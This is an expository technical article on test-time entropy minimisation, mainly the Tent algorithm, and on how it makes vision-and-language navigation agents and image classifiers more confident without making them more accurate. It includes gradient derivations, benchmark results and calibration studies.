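# Entropy minimisation at test time and confident errors in embodied agents

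## Test-time adaptation, entropy and navigation agents

Entropy minimisation at test time adjusts a trained model while it is in use. It changes the model's parameters to make its predictions on new inputs more certain, without being given the correct answers. Researchers established the method on tasks such as image classification and have since applied it to embodied agents, which are real or simulated robots that see through a camera and act on what they see.

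*Asking Less, Adapting Better* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated episode in which a navigation agent is placed in a building it did not see in training. It is told to go to the balcony and find the book closest to the lantern on the table. The agent takes a plausible turn at a branching point and stops in the living room. In a real house, nobody would have marked the correct route in advance, so no label would reveal the mistake. But at every step the agent has a set of probabilities over its possible moves. Its certainty can be computed from these probabilities, and entropy minimisation uses only that measure.

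Making such an agent more certain does not show whether it is right. The update is the same whether the agent is heading for the balcony or the living room. Ko, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Active Test-time Vision-Language Navigation*, warn that agents "may become overconfident in incorrect actions without sufficient contextual grounding". Part of this objection follows from the definition of entropy, which measures how certain an agent is regardless of whether it is right. Only tests can show how often the method does harm, and whether that harm outweighs the benefit when the model's leading guess is correct. Nearly all the tests on agents so far have run in simulated buildings.

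### Shift, adaptation and entropy

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. For an indoor agent, Wang and colleagues list new room layouts, different lighting and instructions with a different level of detail. Gao, Yao and Xu (2024) add unfamiliar room types and objects in *Fast-Slow Test-Time Adaptation for Online Vision-and-Language Navigation*. Training on more buildings would help, but Ko and colleagues point out that collecting expert demonstrations across enough of them is often impractical. The agent also has no annotations to learn from once it is in use. Test-time adaptation (TTA) changes the trained model during use, based on the unlabelled inputs it receives. Entropy minimisation is one of several forms of TTA.

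Entropy measures how spread out a probability distribution is. If an agent has several possible moves and gives move i the probability pᵢ, the entropy is

H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ

where the sum runs over all the moves. With natural logarithms and four possible moves, it takes values such as these:

| Probabilities of the four moves | Entropy | Entropy divided by log 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 1.39 | 1.00 |
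| 0.70, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.94 | 0.68 |
| 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last column gives what Wang and colleagues call normalised entropy. It always lies between 0 and 1, so steps can be compared even when the number of possible moves changes, as it does from one doorway to the next.

The formula uses only the probabilities. If the 0.70 in the second row moved from the balcony door to the living room door, the entropy would still be 0.94. A confident error, meaning a wrong action to which the model gives high probability, therefore has the same low entropy as a confident success.

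Confidence is the probability that a model gives to the option it chooses, and calibration is how closely that confidence matches how often the model is right. An agent that gives its chosen move a probability of 0.70 on a hundred occasions, and is right on seventy of them, is well calibrated. Suppose an update raises each 0.70 to 0.97 without changing the choices. The entropy drops from 0.94 to 0.17, but the agent is still right seventy times in a hundred, so its calibration is much worse. Detecting this requires knowing which moves were right, so calibration cannot be measured from unlabelled predictions alone, however many there are.

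Grounding is the name for what is missing: information from the world, a person or a checker about whether an action was right, beyond the model's own confidence. (Navigation researchers also use the word for linking a phrase such as "the bar chair" to the right object in an image, which is a different matter.)

An agent's uncertainty can fall because the agent learned something or because an update forced it down. Suppose an agent in a corridor assigns a probability of 0.6 to a door on the left and 0.4 to a door on the right, an entropy of 0.67. It moves closer, its camera picks up daylight and a railing behind the left door, and the probabilities shift to 0.9 and 0.1, an entropy of 0.33. If the camera had picked up a wardrobe instead, the same step could have favoured the right door or left the agent less certain than before. Now suppose the agent stays where it is, and an entropy update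 alters its parameters until the old image yields the same 0.9 and 0.1. The update would have lowered the entropy whatever was behind the door, so the fall is no evidence that the agent has learned anything.

The argument for entropy minimisation assumes, as Ko and colleagues state, that more certain predictions tend to be more accurate. This is reasonable when the model's top prediction is usually right. The model also uses the updated parameters for every later input, so an update made at one doorway can improve or worsen the agent's choice at the next.

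### How a navigation agent chooses a step

Most of the evidence about agents comes from vision-and-language navigation (VLN), the task of following a written instruction through a building using camera views. *Vision-and-Language Navigation* (Anderson, Wu and colleagues, 2017) gave the task its standard form. Its simulator uses panoramic photographs of 90 real buildings, taken at points 2.25 metres apart on average. A graph links the points a robot could travel between, and the agent moves by jumping from one point to the next. A typical building has 117 points, each with about four neighbours.

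At the start of an episode, which is one attempt at one instruction, the agent receives the instruction as text. At each step it receives the panorama around its current position as 36 images, covering twelve compass directions at three vertical camera angles, together with the neighbouring points it could move to. A neural network combines the instruction, the current images and a history of what the agent has seen and done, and produces a raw score, or logit, for each candidate location and one for stopping. The network converts these scores into probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing it by the sum of all the exponentials. This assignment of probabilities to actions is the agent's policy.

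The agent then takes the most probable action, whether its probability is 0.40 or 0.97, so an observer would see the same step in both cases. This action determines the next panorama and becomes part of the history, whereas an image classifier's next image does not depend on its last answer.

Anderson, Chang and colleagues (2018) argued in *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents* that an agent should have to signal that it has finished, because otherwise it gets credit for passing the goal by chance. The stop action competes with the movement actions for probability, so an update that sharpens the policy can reinforce a premature stop as easily as a wrong turn.

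### Benchmarks and scores

Three benchmarks recur in research on adaptation. Room-to-Room (R2R), which Anderson, Wu and colleagues released with their simulator, has 21,567 step-by-step instructions averaging 29 words each. One instruction directs the agent up a flight of stairs, to the right, past a bathroom and to the side of a bed. The routes are about 10 metres long and take four to six jumps.

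*REVERIE* (Qi, Wu and colleagues, 2019) uses shorter requests that name a distant object and leave the agent to find the way. A typical request is "Push in the bar chair, in the kitchen, by the oven." The agent has to reach the chair and pick it out from the other objects in view, but it doesn't have to push it. Because the requests give so little guidance about the route, REVERIE requires much more exploration than R2R.

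Krantz, Wijmans and colleagues (2020) introduced the third, R2R-CE, in *Beyond the Nav-Graph*. They objected that jumping between fixed points leaves out much of what a robot has to do. A graph always gives the agent its exact position and the places it can go next, and lets it move between them without steering around obstacles. In R2R-CE the agent moves through a continuous 3D model of the building in steps of 0.25 metres and turns of 15 degrees, and it can get stuck on the furniture. An average route takes about 56 actions.

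Each benchmark separates seen from unseen buildings. R2R uses 61 buildings for training, 11 for the "validation unseen" split and 18 for a final test, while the "validation seen" split has new instructions in the training buildings. The difference between the two validation scores serves as a measure of how much distribution shift lowers an agent's performance. Anderson, Wu and colleagues found that their first trained agent succeeded on 38.6% of seen episodes and 21.8% of unseen ones. An agent that moved at random scored 15.9% and 16.3%, which suggests that the unseen buildings are not simply harder. But the shift is probably milder than what a household robot would face. All the buildings come from one collection of scans, in which Anderson, Wu and colleagues noted very few people and mostly "scrupulously clean and tidy" living spaces.

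The success rate (SR) is the percentage of episodes in which the agent stops close enough to the goal, usually within 3 metres. It takes no account of the route, so an agent could raise it by wandering through the whole house. Success weighted by path length (SPL), which Anderson, Chang and colleagues proposed, corrects for this:

SPL = (1/N) Σᵢ Sᵢ · ℓᵢ / max(dᵢ, ℓᵢ)

Here N is the number of episodes, Sᵢ is 1 if episode i succeeded and 0 if it failed, ℓᵢ is the length of the shortest route to the goal, and dᵢ is the distance the agent travelled. Suppose the shortest route is 10 metres in each of four episodes. The agent succeeds three times, after travelling 10, 12.5 and 20 metres, and fails once. The successes add 1, 0.8 and 0.5 to the sum, and the failure adds 0. The success rate is 75%, and SPL is 2.3 divided by 4, or 57.5%.

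*ObjectNav Revisited* (2020) lists several defects of SPL. The metric does not penalise turning on the spot, its binary definition of success makes the average noisy, and scores from datasets with very different route lengths are not comparable. A change in SPL is therefore most informative when measured for the same agent on the same split.

### The base agents

Adaptation starts from a trained agent, and three such agents come up repeatedly. *History Aware Multimodal Transformer for Vision-and-Language Navigation* (Chen, Guhur and colleagues, 2021) presents HAMT, which keeps a record of every earlier panorama and action and chooses among the neighbouring points. *Think Global, Act Local* (Chen, Guhur and colleagues, 2022) presents DUET, which builds a map as it goes. One part of the network scores all the unvisited places on the map from a coarse summary of each, and another scores the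 immediate neighbours from the detailed view. A learned weight between 0 and 1 mixes the two sets of scores. If the highest-scoring place is several rooms back, DUET plans the shortest route there through the places it knows. If it runs out of steps, it returns to the place where its stop probability was highest, so even its fallback relies on its own confidence.

GOAT, the third agent, starts with higher scores than DUET on REVERIE. The table gives validation results for all three agents before adaptation, in per cent. The HAMT and DUET figures are from the DUET paper, and the GOAT figures are from Wang and colleagues.

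| Agent on REVERIE | SR, seen | SR, unseen | SPL, seen | SPL, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAMT | 43.29 | 32.95 | 40.19 | 30.20 |
| DUET | 71.75 | 46.98 | 63.94 | 33.73 |
| GOAT | 80.74 | 53.82 | 73.44 | 37.52 |

DUET's success rate (SR) is about 25 percentage points lower in unseen buildings than in seen ones, and GOAT's is about 27 points lower. Some of this drop may reflect which buildings were assigned to which split, since DUET reaches 52.51% on the separate test set, which also consists of unseen buildings. DUET's successful routes also become less direct. Their average efficiency, calculated as SPL divided by SR, falls from 0.89 in seen buildings to 0.72 in unseen ones. However, indirect routes don't always indicate a poor navigator. The people Qi and colleagues tested on REVERIE's unseen buildings succeeded 81.51% of the time with an SPL of 53.66%, an efficiency of only 0.66.

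## How minimising entropy changes a prediction

An entropy update changes a prediction by changing its logits. For each logit, the gradient of the entropy gives the rate at which entropy rises as that logit alone increases. Gradient descent moves each logit slightly against its gradient, so the entropy falls.

### The gradient

Write zⱼ for the logit of option j. Raising zⱼ raises pⱼ and lowers every other probability, because the probabilities have to sum to 1. The exact rates are

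∂pⱼ/∂zⱼ = pⱼ(1 − pⱼ), and ∂pᵢ/∂zⱼ = −pᵢpⱼ for every other option i.

Differentiating H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ and substituting these rates gives

∂H/∂zⱼ = −Σᵢ (∂pᵢ/∂zⱼ)(log pᵢ + 1) = −pⱼ(log pⱼ + 1) + pⱼ Σᵢ pᵢ(log pᵢ + 1).

The last sum equals 1 − H, since the probabilities sum to 1 and Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ is −H. The ones then cancel, which leaves

∂H/∂zⱼ = −pⱼ(log pⱼ + H).

A gradient descent step of size η on the entropy H adds η · pⱼ(log pⱼ + H) to each logit, where pⱼ is the predicted probability of class or action j. This raises the logit when pⱼ is greater than exp(−H) and lowers it when pⱼ is smaller. Wang, Zhang and colleagues derive the underlying gradient formula for the action logits of a navigation agent, and *Local Margin Restoration for Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (2026) derives it for image classification.

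For example, an agent might give three possible moves probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The entropy is about 1.03, so the threshold exp(−H) is about 0.36, and only the leading move is above it. A step of size 1 adds 0.17 to the leading logit and subtracts 0.05 and 0.12 from the other two. The table shows five such steps, and its last column shows how much the next step would add to the leading logit.

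| Steps taken | Probabilities | Entropy | Threshold | Next push on the leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 | 1.03 | 0.36 | 0.17 |
| 1 | 0.56, 0.27, 0.17 | 0.98 | 0.38 | 0.22 |
| 2 | 0.64, 0.23, 0.13 | 0.89 | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| 3 | 0.73, 0.17, 0.10 | 0.76 | 0.47 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 0.82, 0.11, 0.07 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.32 |
| 5 | 0.88, 0.07, 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.64 | 0.28 |

The agent's preferred move stayed the same throughout, while its confidence in that move rose from 50% to 88%.

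More than one option can be above the threshold. With probabilities of 0.45, 0.40, 0.10 and 0.05, the threshold is 0.33, so a step raises the two highest logits. It raises the higher one by more (0.14 against 0.08), which widens the gap between them. *CAMA* (2026), a paper on adapting models that link images and text, proves that in general an entropy step on the logits widens the gap between the top option and every other option. It also proves that the highest probability is always at least exp(−H). If the entropy falls to 0.1, for example, the agent must give some move a probability of at least 0.90.

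An update that acted only on the logits of one prediction would therefore never correct a mistake. If the model ranks the wrong door first, it will still rank that door first after the update, with more confidence. Any gain in accuracy has to come from how an update affects other predictions.

### Where the push is strongest

The push is zero when all the options are equally likely, because each probability then sits exactly at the threshold. It also fades as one option approaches certainty. *Multi-Label Test-Time Adaptation with Bound Entropy Minimization* (2025) uses a form of the gradient in which both facts are easy to see. The push on option i is a sum of comparisons with every other option l:

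Σₗ pᵢ pₗ log(pᵢ/pₗ).

The logarithm is zero when two options are equally probable, and the product in front of it is close to zero when one of them has almost no probability.

With two options there is a single comparison, and the push on the leader is p(1 − p) log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the leader's probability. It peaks when p is about 0.82:

| Probability of the leading option | Push on its logit |
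|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 0.10 |
| 0.82 | 0.22 |
| 0.97 | 0.10 |
| 0.999 | 0.01 |

Moderately confident predictions influence the update most, whether they are right or wrong. For example, entropy minimisation pushes a prediction that gives a probability of 0.82 to choosing a door more than twice as hard as one that gives it 0.60.

In *Decoupled Entropy Minimization*, Ma, Li and Xiang (2025) regard it as a defect that the most certain inputs contribute almost nothing to the updates, because they consider these inputs the most reliable ones to learn from. They rescaled the updates so that such inputs count for more, and tested the change on ImageNet-C, a large set of artificially corrupted photographs. Accuracy rose from 40.0% to 43.7% with one network but only from 53.1% to 54.0% with another. Any such rescaling also gives more influence to predictions that are certain but wrong.

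### How one update reaches other predictions

In practice, the update changes parameters that all inputs share, so adapting to one input can change the predictions for others. *Entropy is not Enough for Test-Time Adaptation* (2024) derives this effect for a simple two-class classifier whose logit is a weighted sum of the input's features. Adapting to one input moves another's logit in proportion to the dot product of the two inputs' features, so their logits move in the same direction when the features are similar and in opposite directions when the features are opposite.

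Suppose a classifier chooses between a left and a right door, and a positive logit means left. Its two weights are −0.1 and 1.62. An image with features (1, 1) has a logit of 1.52 and a left-door probability of 0.82. An image with features (1, 0) has a logit of −0.1 and a left-door probability of 0.48, so the classifier chooses right. One entropy-minimisation step of size 1 on the first image adds 0.22 to both weights. This raises the second image's logit to 0.12 and its left-door probability to 0.53, so the classifier now chooses left. The logit of a third image, with features (1, −1), doesn't change because the effects of the two weight changes cancel.

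The update changed the classifier's answer for the second image from the right door to the left, although it never used that image. This fixed an error if the left door was correct and caused one if the right door was. For the classifier as a whole, *Entropy is not Enough for Test-Time Adaptation* shows that an update brings the average logits of the two classes closer together when the input used for the update, taken with its predicted label, points the opposite way from the real difference between the classes. This happens most easily when the predicted label is wrong.

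### The Tent algorithm

Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, turned the objective into a procedure for adapting a trained image classifier with no loss other than entropy. The name is short for "test entropy". Tent changes only the network's normalisation layers. Such a layer takes each channel of features, subtracts the mean μ and divides by the standard deviation σ. It then multiplies the result by a scale γ and adds a shift β:

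x′ = γ · (x − μ)/σ + β.

The mean and standard deviation are statistics that a layer measures from data, whereas training sets the scale and shift by gradient descent. Tent treats the two pairs differently:

1. Before adaptation it discards the means and standard deviations from the training data. It marks the scales and shifts in all normalisation layers as adjustable, and freezes every other parameter.
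2. A batch of unlabelled test images arrives. As the images pass through the network, each normalisation layer in turn measures a new mean and standard deviation from that batch.
3. The network outputs its predictions for the batch, and these are the answers the user receives.
4. Tent averages the entropy of the predictions and passes its gradient back through the network to the scales and shifts.
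5. It takes one descent step on them. The altered values apply from the next batch onwards, and the procedure returns to step 2.

Each image thus needs one forward pass, used for both prediction and adaptation, and one backward pass. A batch benefits immediately from its own statistics, but it benefits from its own entropy update only if the user runs it through the network again. An offline version adapts to all the test data before predicting.

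The batch supplies enough images to estimate the statistics and makes the objective harder to satisfy trivially. Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues note that the easiest way to minimise the entropy of a single prediction is to give all the probability to the class that is already most probable. With a batch, the same small set of parameters has to lower the entropy of predictions for many different images. They used batches of 64 images for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and 128 for smaller datasets.

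The scales and shifts make up less than 1% of the network's parameters. In tests, adapting every parameter instead never improved on the original model. Adapting only the last layer helped at first, but accuracy declined as optimisation continued.

### What Tent achieved on images

Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues tested Tent mainly on standard image collections that other researchers had corrupted in 15 ways, at five levels of severity. On ImageNet-C, Tent's average error was 44.0%, the best published result at the time. Re-estimating the normalisation statistics without the entropy update gave 49.9%, and a leading method that changed the training instead gave 50.2%. The table shows error rates on three smaller tests. Two use the CIFAR sets, which contain small images in 10 or 100 classes, at the highest level of corruption. In the last row, a model trained on photographed house numbers reads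 handwritten digits.

| Test | No adaptation | New statistics only | Tent |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 40.8% | 17.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-100-C | 67.2% | 42.6% | 37.3% |
| House numbers to handwritten digits | 18.2% | 15.7% | 10.0% |

The columns show the effect of each part of the method. On CIFAR-10-C, new statistics reduced error by 23.5 percentage points, and the entropy update reduced it by only another 3.0. On the digits, the entropy update accounted for more of the improvement. Results for Tent as a whole can therefore overstate what minimising entropy contributes.

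The entropy update can also produce large gains when a network has no batch statistics to replace. Ma and colleagues ran Tent on ViT-B/16, an image network with layer normalisation, which computes the mean and standard deviation within each input. Its accuracy on ImageNet-C rose from 38.8% to 53.1%. A navigation agent built on a transformer is closer to this case, because transformers usually have layer normalisation.

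These figures are now mainly of historical interest. In the same comparison by Ma and colleagues, a successor that selects which inputs to learn from reached 65.1%. But *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (2026), a survey, reports that most methods for adapting to a changing stream of images still build on entropy minimisation, usually with other terms added.

### Why lower entropy can mean fewer errors

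The theoretical case for minimising entropy is older than Tent. Grandvalet and Bengio (2004), in *Semi-supervised Learning by Entropy Minimization*, studied how a classifier trained on a few labelled examples could also learn from many unlabelled ones. They pointed out that unlabelled examples carry no information about the labels unless one assumes some relationship between them. They assumed that the classes are well separated, so that the boundary between them runs through a region with few examples. Earlier theory supported this choice by showing that unlabelled examples become less informative as classes overlap.

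An example shows how lowering entropy uses this assumption. Half the inputs lie at −2 on a line and half at +2, and each group is one class. The classifier places a boundary at b and gives an input at x the probability 1/(1 + exp(−2(x − b))) of belonging to the right-hand class. Distribution shift has left the boundary at 1.5, too close to the right-hand group. The classifier still assigns that group correctly, but with a probability of only 0.73, and the average entropy is 0.29 nats. Moving the boundary left lowers the entropy, which falls to 0.09 nats when the boundary reaches 0, halfway between the groups. If the groups were spread out, this move would also correct the classification of any right-hand inputs between 0 and 1.5.

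If the boundary starts at 2.5 instead, the average entropy is again 0.29, but the classifier mislabels the right-hand group, and entropy falls as the boundary moves further right. Descent therefore moves the boundary away from both groups until the classifier confidently puts every input in the left-hand class, which is known as collapse. The two starting points have almost the same entropy but lead to opposite results. *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification* (2026) makes the more general point that many parameter settings can have almost the same minimal entropy but classify the inputs differently.

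The example also held constant how steeply the probability changes around the boundary. If that slope could increase without limit, the classifier could reach almost zero entropy with the boundary still at 1.5. Grandvalet and Bengio prevented this with a penalty that kept the classifier smooth. Tent has no such penalty, and its scale parameters can enlarge the logits, which raises confidence even if no answer changes. *ZeroSiam* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) recorded rapid growth in the size of the logits when Tent adapted a network to images with artificial snow.

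Grandvalet and Bengio also used labels as a safeguard. They trained a classifier on the sum of two terms, its fit to labelled examples and the entropy of its predictions on unlabelled ones, and chose the weight of the entropy term by checking performance on labelled data. Across 75 artificial problems, the average error was 14.1% with the entropy term and 14.9% without it, and the benefit was largest where the classes overlapped least. They then built a problem that violated the assumption, with the true boundary cutting through the middle of each cluster. The weight they chose with the check was close to zero, so the classifier performed almost the same as one trained without the unlabelled data. At test time there are no labels for this check, and Tent minimises entropy alone.

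### The evidence that confident predictions are better

Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues justified minimising entropy without labels by observing that, on corrupted CIFAR-100 images, predictions with lower entropy had lower error rates. This is a correlation across different images under one fixed model. They found a weaker relationship when they updated the model to lower entropy. Over 75 combinations of corruption and severity, entropy and loss (a measure of error computed from the true labels) both fell in most cases, but their changes had a rank correlation of only 0.22.

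In *The Entropy Enigma*, Press, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2024) cast more doubt on the explanation that the update works by strengthening correct answers. They took ImageNet photographs with added noise and removed the 45% that the model initially classified correctly. They adapted the model with Tent on the remaining images and measured its accuracy on separate photographs. Accuracy rose by 10.50 percentage points, compared with 12.38 when they kept all the images. When they removed every image whose correct class was among the model's top ten guesses, accuracy still rose by 7.88 points.

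Press and colleagues found an explanation in the network's internal features. Early in adaptation, the images' features formed tighter clusters that stayed close to the average features of the training classes. Noise had shifted these features, and adaptation partly corrected the shift for many images at once, including images the network had not seen. This fits the fact that updating shared parameters for one prediction also changes others. After many more steps, the clusters drifted away from the training classes and accuracy fell.

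The update can therefore help even when the model's leading guess is wrong for some inputs that drive it, as long as the shared change moves most inputs towards the right class. The gains on images are evidence that this can happen, but they come from tests in which noise or blur changed thousands of independent images in a similar way.

### What the method requires

Entropy minimisation needs a starting model that is already accurate enough. When Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues reversed the digit test, so that a model trained on handwritten digits was tested on house numbers, Tent raised its error from 71.3% to 79.8%. The classes also have to remain distinguishable after the shift. *Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse* (2026), a paper on medical images, reports that a shift can merge the clusters of different classes before adaptation starts, and that minimising entropy then reinforces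 the wrong grouping.

Whether entropy minimisation helps also depends on the type of shift. Tent brought no improvement on two test sets that researchers made by repeating the original data collection for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Models make more errors on these sets than on the originals, but no single corruption accounts for the shift. An unfamiliar house may be more like this case than like a noisy camera, since its rooms and objects differ from those in training while the image quality can be the same.

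In *Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World*, Niu, Wu and colleagues (2023) identified three features of the usual tests that Tent's success may depend on: all the images in a batch have the same kind of corruption, the batches are reasonably large, and the classes are balanced. Each feature makes the estimates of the mean and standard deviation more reliable. A mixture of corruptions has no single correct mean, a few images give a poor estimate, and a run of images from one class biases the estimate towards that class. Layer normalisation avoids these problems, and Niu and colleagues found it more stable, though adaptation still failed in some cases.

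Later tests confirm that Tent's benefit depends on the setting. *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (2026) compared three methods on CIFAR-10-C and found that Tent gave the largest average benefit, especially under the severest noise. But its accuracy did not consistently rise or fall as the batch grew, so a larger batch is not necessarily better. Ma and colleagues presented the corruptions one after another without restoring the original model in between. With a ResNet50 network, Tent's accuracy was 31.2%, compared with 31.5% for the unadapted model and 40.0% for Tent on each corruption separately. With ViT-B/16 in the same sequence, Tent reached 58.6% with one standard optimiser and 48.5% with another.

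A navigation agent meets few of these conditions. It works through one episode at a time, so Wang, Zhang and colleagues test adaptation with a batch size of 1. They also update all the agent's parameters, which never helped in the original image tests, though they use very small learning rates, between 0.0000006 and 0.000006. Consecutive panoramas come from neighbouring points in the same building, so they are far more alike than the photographs in a shuffled batch.

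## How the same update makes errors more confident

In the three-option example, five entropy-minimisation steps changed the agent's probabilities from 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20 to 0.88, 0.07 and 0.05. If the second move was the right one, the update cut the probability of the right move from 0.30 to about 0.07 while improving the entropy from 1.03 to 0.45.

The update also makes the mistake harder to undo. Before the update, the odds of the wrong move against the right one were 5 to 3, so a new camera image that doubled the relative odds of the right move would have changed the agent's choice. After the update, the odds are about 12 to 1, and the same image would not change the choice.

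If new evidence had instead corrected the agent and brought the probabilities to 0.07, 0.88 and 0.05, the entropy would also be 0.45. An engineer watching the loss fall therefore can't tell a corrected prediction from an error that has become more confident. The update can also amplify a slight initial preference. If the agent gives two doors probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49, ten steps of size 1 on the logits raise the 0.51 to 0.86.

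In *Tent*, Wang and colleagues acknowledged that too much progress on a substitute task can harm performance on the real one, so other self-supervised methods have to limit their updates. They argued that entropy minimisation needs no such limits because entropy directly measures the predictions for the real task. Later measurements count against this argument.

### Calibration before and after adaptation

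The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, researchers sort predictions into bins by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin. An agent that always reports a confidence of 0.97 and is right 70% of the time has an ECE of 27 percentage points.

Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Respect Your Zero-Shot Uncertainty*, measured ECE before and after adapting CLIP, a model that links images to text and can sort pictures into any categories a user names in words. One method, test-time prompt tuning (TPT), makes many cropped and flipped copies of an image, keeps those with the most confident predictions, and adjusts the text prompt to lower the entropy of their average prediction. TPS instead shifts the reference points that stand for the classes,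 and TDA refines predictions with a cache of features from earlier test images. The table gives averages over four difficult variants of ImageNet.

| Method | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, no adaptation | 57.19% | 4.97% |
| TPT | 59.80% | 12.09% |
| TDA | 58.51% | 10.93% |
| TPS | 63.23% | 28.47% |

All three methods made CLIP more accurate but its confidence less trustworthy. TDA's result suggests that the problem extends beyond methods that tune a prompt to lower entropy.

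Jiang and colleagues separated the rise in confidence from changes of answer by looking at images for which the top answer stayed the same. On ImageNet-A, one of the four variants, TPT left the answer unchanged for 82.85% of images. Accuracy on these images could not change, but average confidence rose by 12.90 percentage points and ECE by 10.50. They then flattened every prediction that adaptation had sharpened back to its original entropy, which does not change the ranking of the classes. This reduced TPT's average ECE over the four variants from 12.09% to 5.64% with no loss of accuracy, so the sharpening accounted for most of the added calibration error.

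Higher confidence can also improve calibration. On Caltech101, a collection of object photographs, CLIP was right more often than its confidence implied. Another adaptation method, DPE, raised both CLIP's confidence and its accuracy, and ECE fell from 5.07% to 1.69%. Restoring the original entropy raised ECE to 5.38%.

*Towards Reliable Test-Time Adaptation* (Nam, Kim and colleagues, 2025) measured Tent's calibration error as the model adapted to CIFAR-10 images with one fixed kind of noise. The error rose steadily and had tripled by the end. *AETTA* (2024) describes a worse case on CIFAR-100 images whose corruption kept changing. Tent's accuracy fell as its confidence rose, and its predictions became concentrated in a few classes.

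A low average calibration error can hide large errors within individual confidence bins. *Contrastive Test-Time Adaptation* (2022) reports that SHOT, an older entropy-based method, had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 2.97% after adaptation on the VisDA-C image benchmark, but its largest gap between confidence and accuracy in any one bin was 39.16 percentage points. A rival method that does not minimise entropy had an ECE of 0.65% and a largest gap of 8.20 points.

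Some inputs should leave a model unsure. *Uncertainty-Calibrated Test-Time Model Adaptation without Forgetting* (2024) gives the example of an image so badly corrupted that the right answer is unclear. Entropy minimisation pushes the model towards certainty even on such inputs. For a navigation agent, the equivalent might be an instruction to enter "the bedroom" in a corridor with two bedrooms.

### Whether low entropy tracks correctness

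The case for entropy minimisation is that confident predictions are more accurate on average. In *What Entropy-Based View Selection Cannot See*, Sukumar and Thayasiyam (2026) asked whether this still holds on the images where it matters most. They studied the recipe TPT introduced, which makes 64 cropped and flipped copies, or views, of each image. Some views show the object clearly and others cut it out, so the recipe uses entropy to decide which to keep.

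Choosing views better can help only when the averaged answer is wrong and at least one view has the right answer. This was the case for between 49% and 73% of all errors. For each image, Sukumar and Thayasiyam computed the chance that a randomly chosen correct view had lower entropy than a randomly chosen incorrect one. This chance would be 0.5 if entropy were useless for telling correct views from incorrect ones, and 1 if it separated them perfectly.

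| Image network | All images | Errors that better selection could fix |
|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer | 0.788 | 0.503 |
| Convolutional network | 0.738 | 0.501 |

Confident views tend to agree with one another, so selecting images for the last column because their average is wrong might simply select those on which confident views are wrong. To address this, Sukumar and Thayasiyam randomly split each image's views into two halves, using one to decide whether the image belonged in the group and the other to test entropy. The figures in the table come from this split, but the results were almost the same without it.

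On the fixable errors, selecting views by entropy gave the right answer for 20.15% of images, compared with 17.17% for random selection. An oracle that chose views using the true labels reached 84.03%. Entropy therefore captured less than a twentieth of the possible gain over random selection, though no rule that works without labels could be expected to match the oracle.

Part of the reason is that entropy ignores which class each probability belongs to. Sukumar and Thayasiyam estimated the effect of losing this information by fitting two models to the same sets of probabilities, one with the probabilities sorted by size and one with each probability tied to its class. Keeping the classes improved results by 8.60 percentage points and helped in all 40 configurations they tried. The comparison used labels, so it measures the information lost by sorting but can't be used as a method at test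 time.

Sukumar and Thayasiyam's audit covers methods that treat each image separately, and they make no claim about methods that adapt to batches, such as Tent. They found that choosing the views produced nearly all of the recipe's accuracy gain on ImageNet-A, 18.94 percentage points, while the entropy step lowered accuracy by 0.03 points. The calibration figures for TPT describe the whole recipe, so the entropy step may be responsible for only part of the damage.

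### How single errors add up

An overconfident answer does limited harm if it affects one input. Collapse requires errors to spread through the parameters that all inputs share.

In a well-trained network, an image's features point in nearly the same direction as the final layer's weights for its class. Chen, Du and colleagues (2025) found in *Neural Collapse in Test-Time Adaptation* that the features of misclassified ImageNet-C images had turned away from the weights of the correct class and towards those of a wrong one. This is partly what misclassification means, since the final layer favours the class whose weights best match the features, but the misalignment also grew as the corruption became more severe. An update that strengthens the predicted class then pulls the shared parameters further in the wrong direction when correction is most needed.

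Researchers disagree about which inputs make adaptation harmful. According to the survey *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time* (2024), the work on EATA, a method that filters its inputs, found that adapting to high-entropy inputs can hurt performance. But in the *Entropy Enigma* test, Press and colleagues removed the images the model had initially classified correctly. The removed images had an average entropy of 1.85, against 2.84 for the full set, so Tent made its gains by learning mostly from uncertain images.

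An error can also spread by shifting predictions towards one class. Suppose a classifier labels five photographs as living rooms or kitchens, where a positive logit means living room. The logits are 2, 1, 0.5, −0.5 and −1.5. The third photograph actually shows a kitchen, so the classifier gets four out of five right. Suppose also that the entropy update changes only one number, which is added to every logit. Changing the shifts in a normalisation layer just before the classifier has this effect. Each update uses a step size of 1 and the summed entropy of the five predictions.

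| Steps taken | Labelled "living room" | Correct | Next shift towards "living room" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 0.18 |
| 1 | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 0.38 |
| 3 | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 0.52 |
| 4 | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 0.65 |
| 5 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 | |

Average entropy falls from 0.55 to 0.34 over the five steps. Each shift towards "living room" weakens the kitchen predictions, which are the only ones opposing it, so the next shift is larger. Once a kitchen photograph's score crosses zero, that photograph also adds to the shift.

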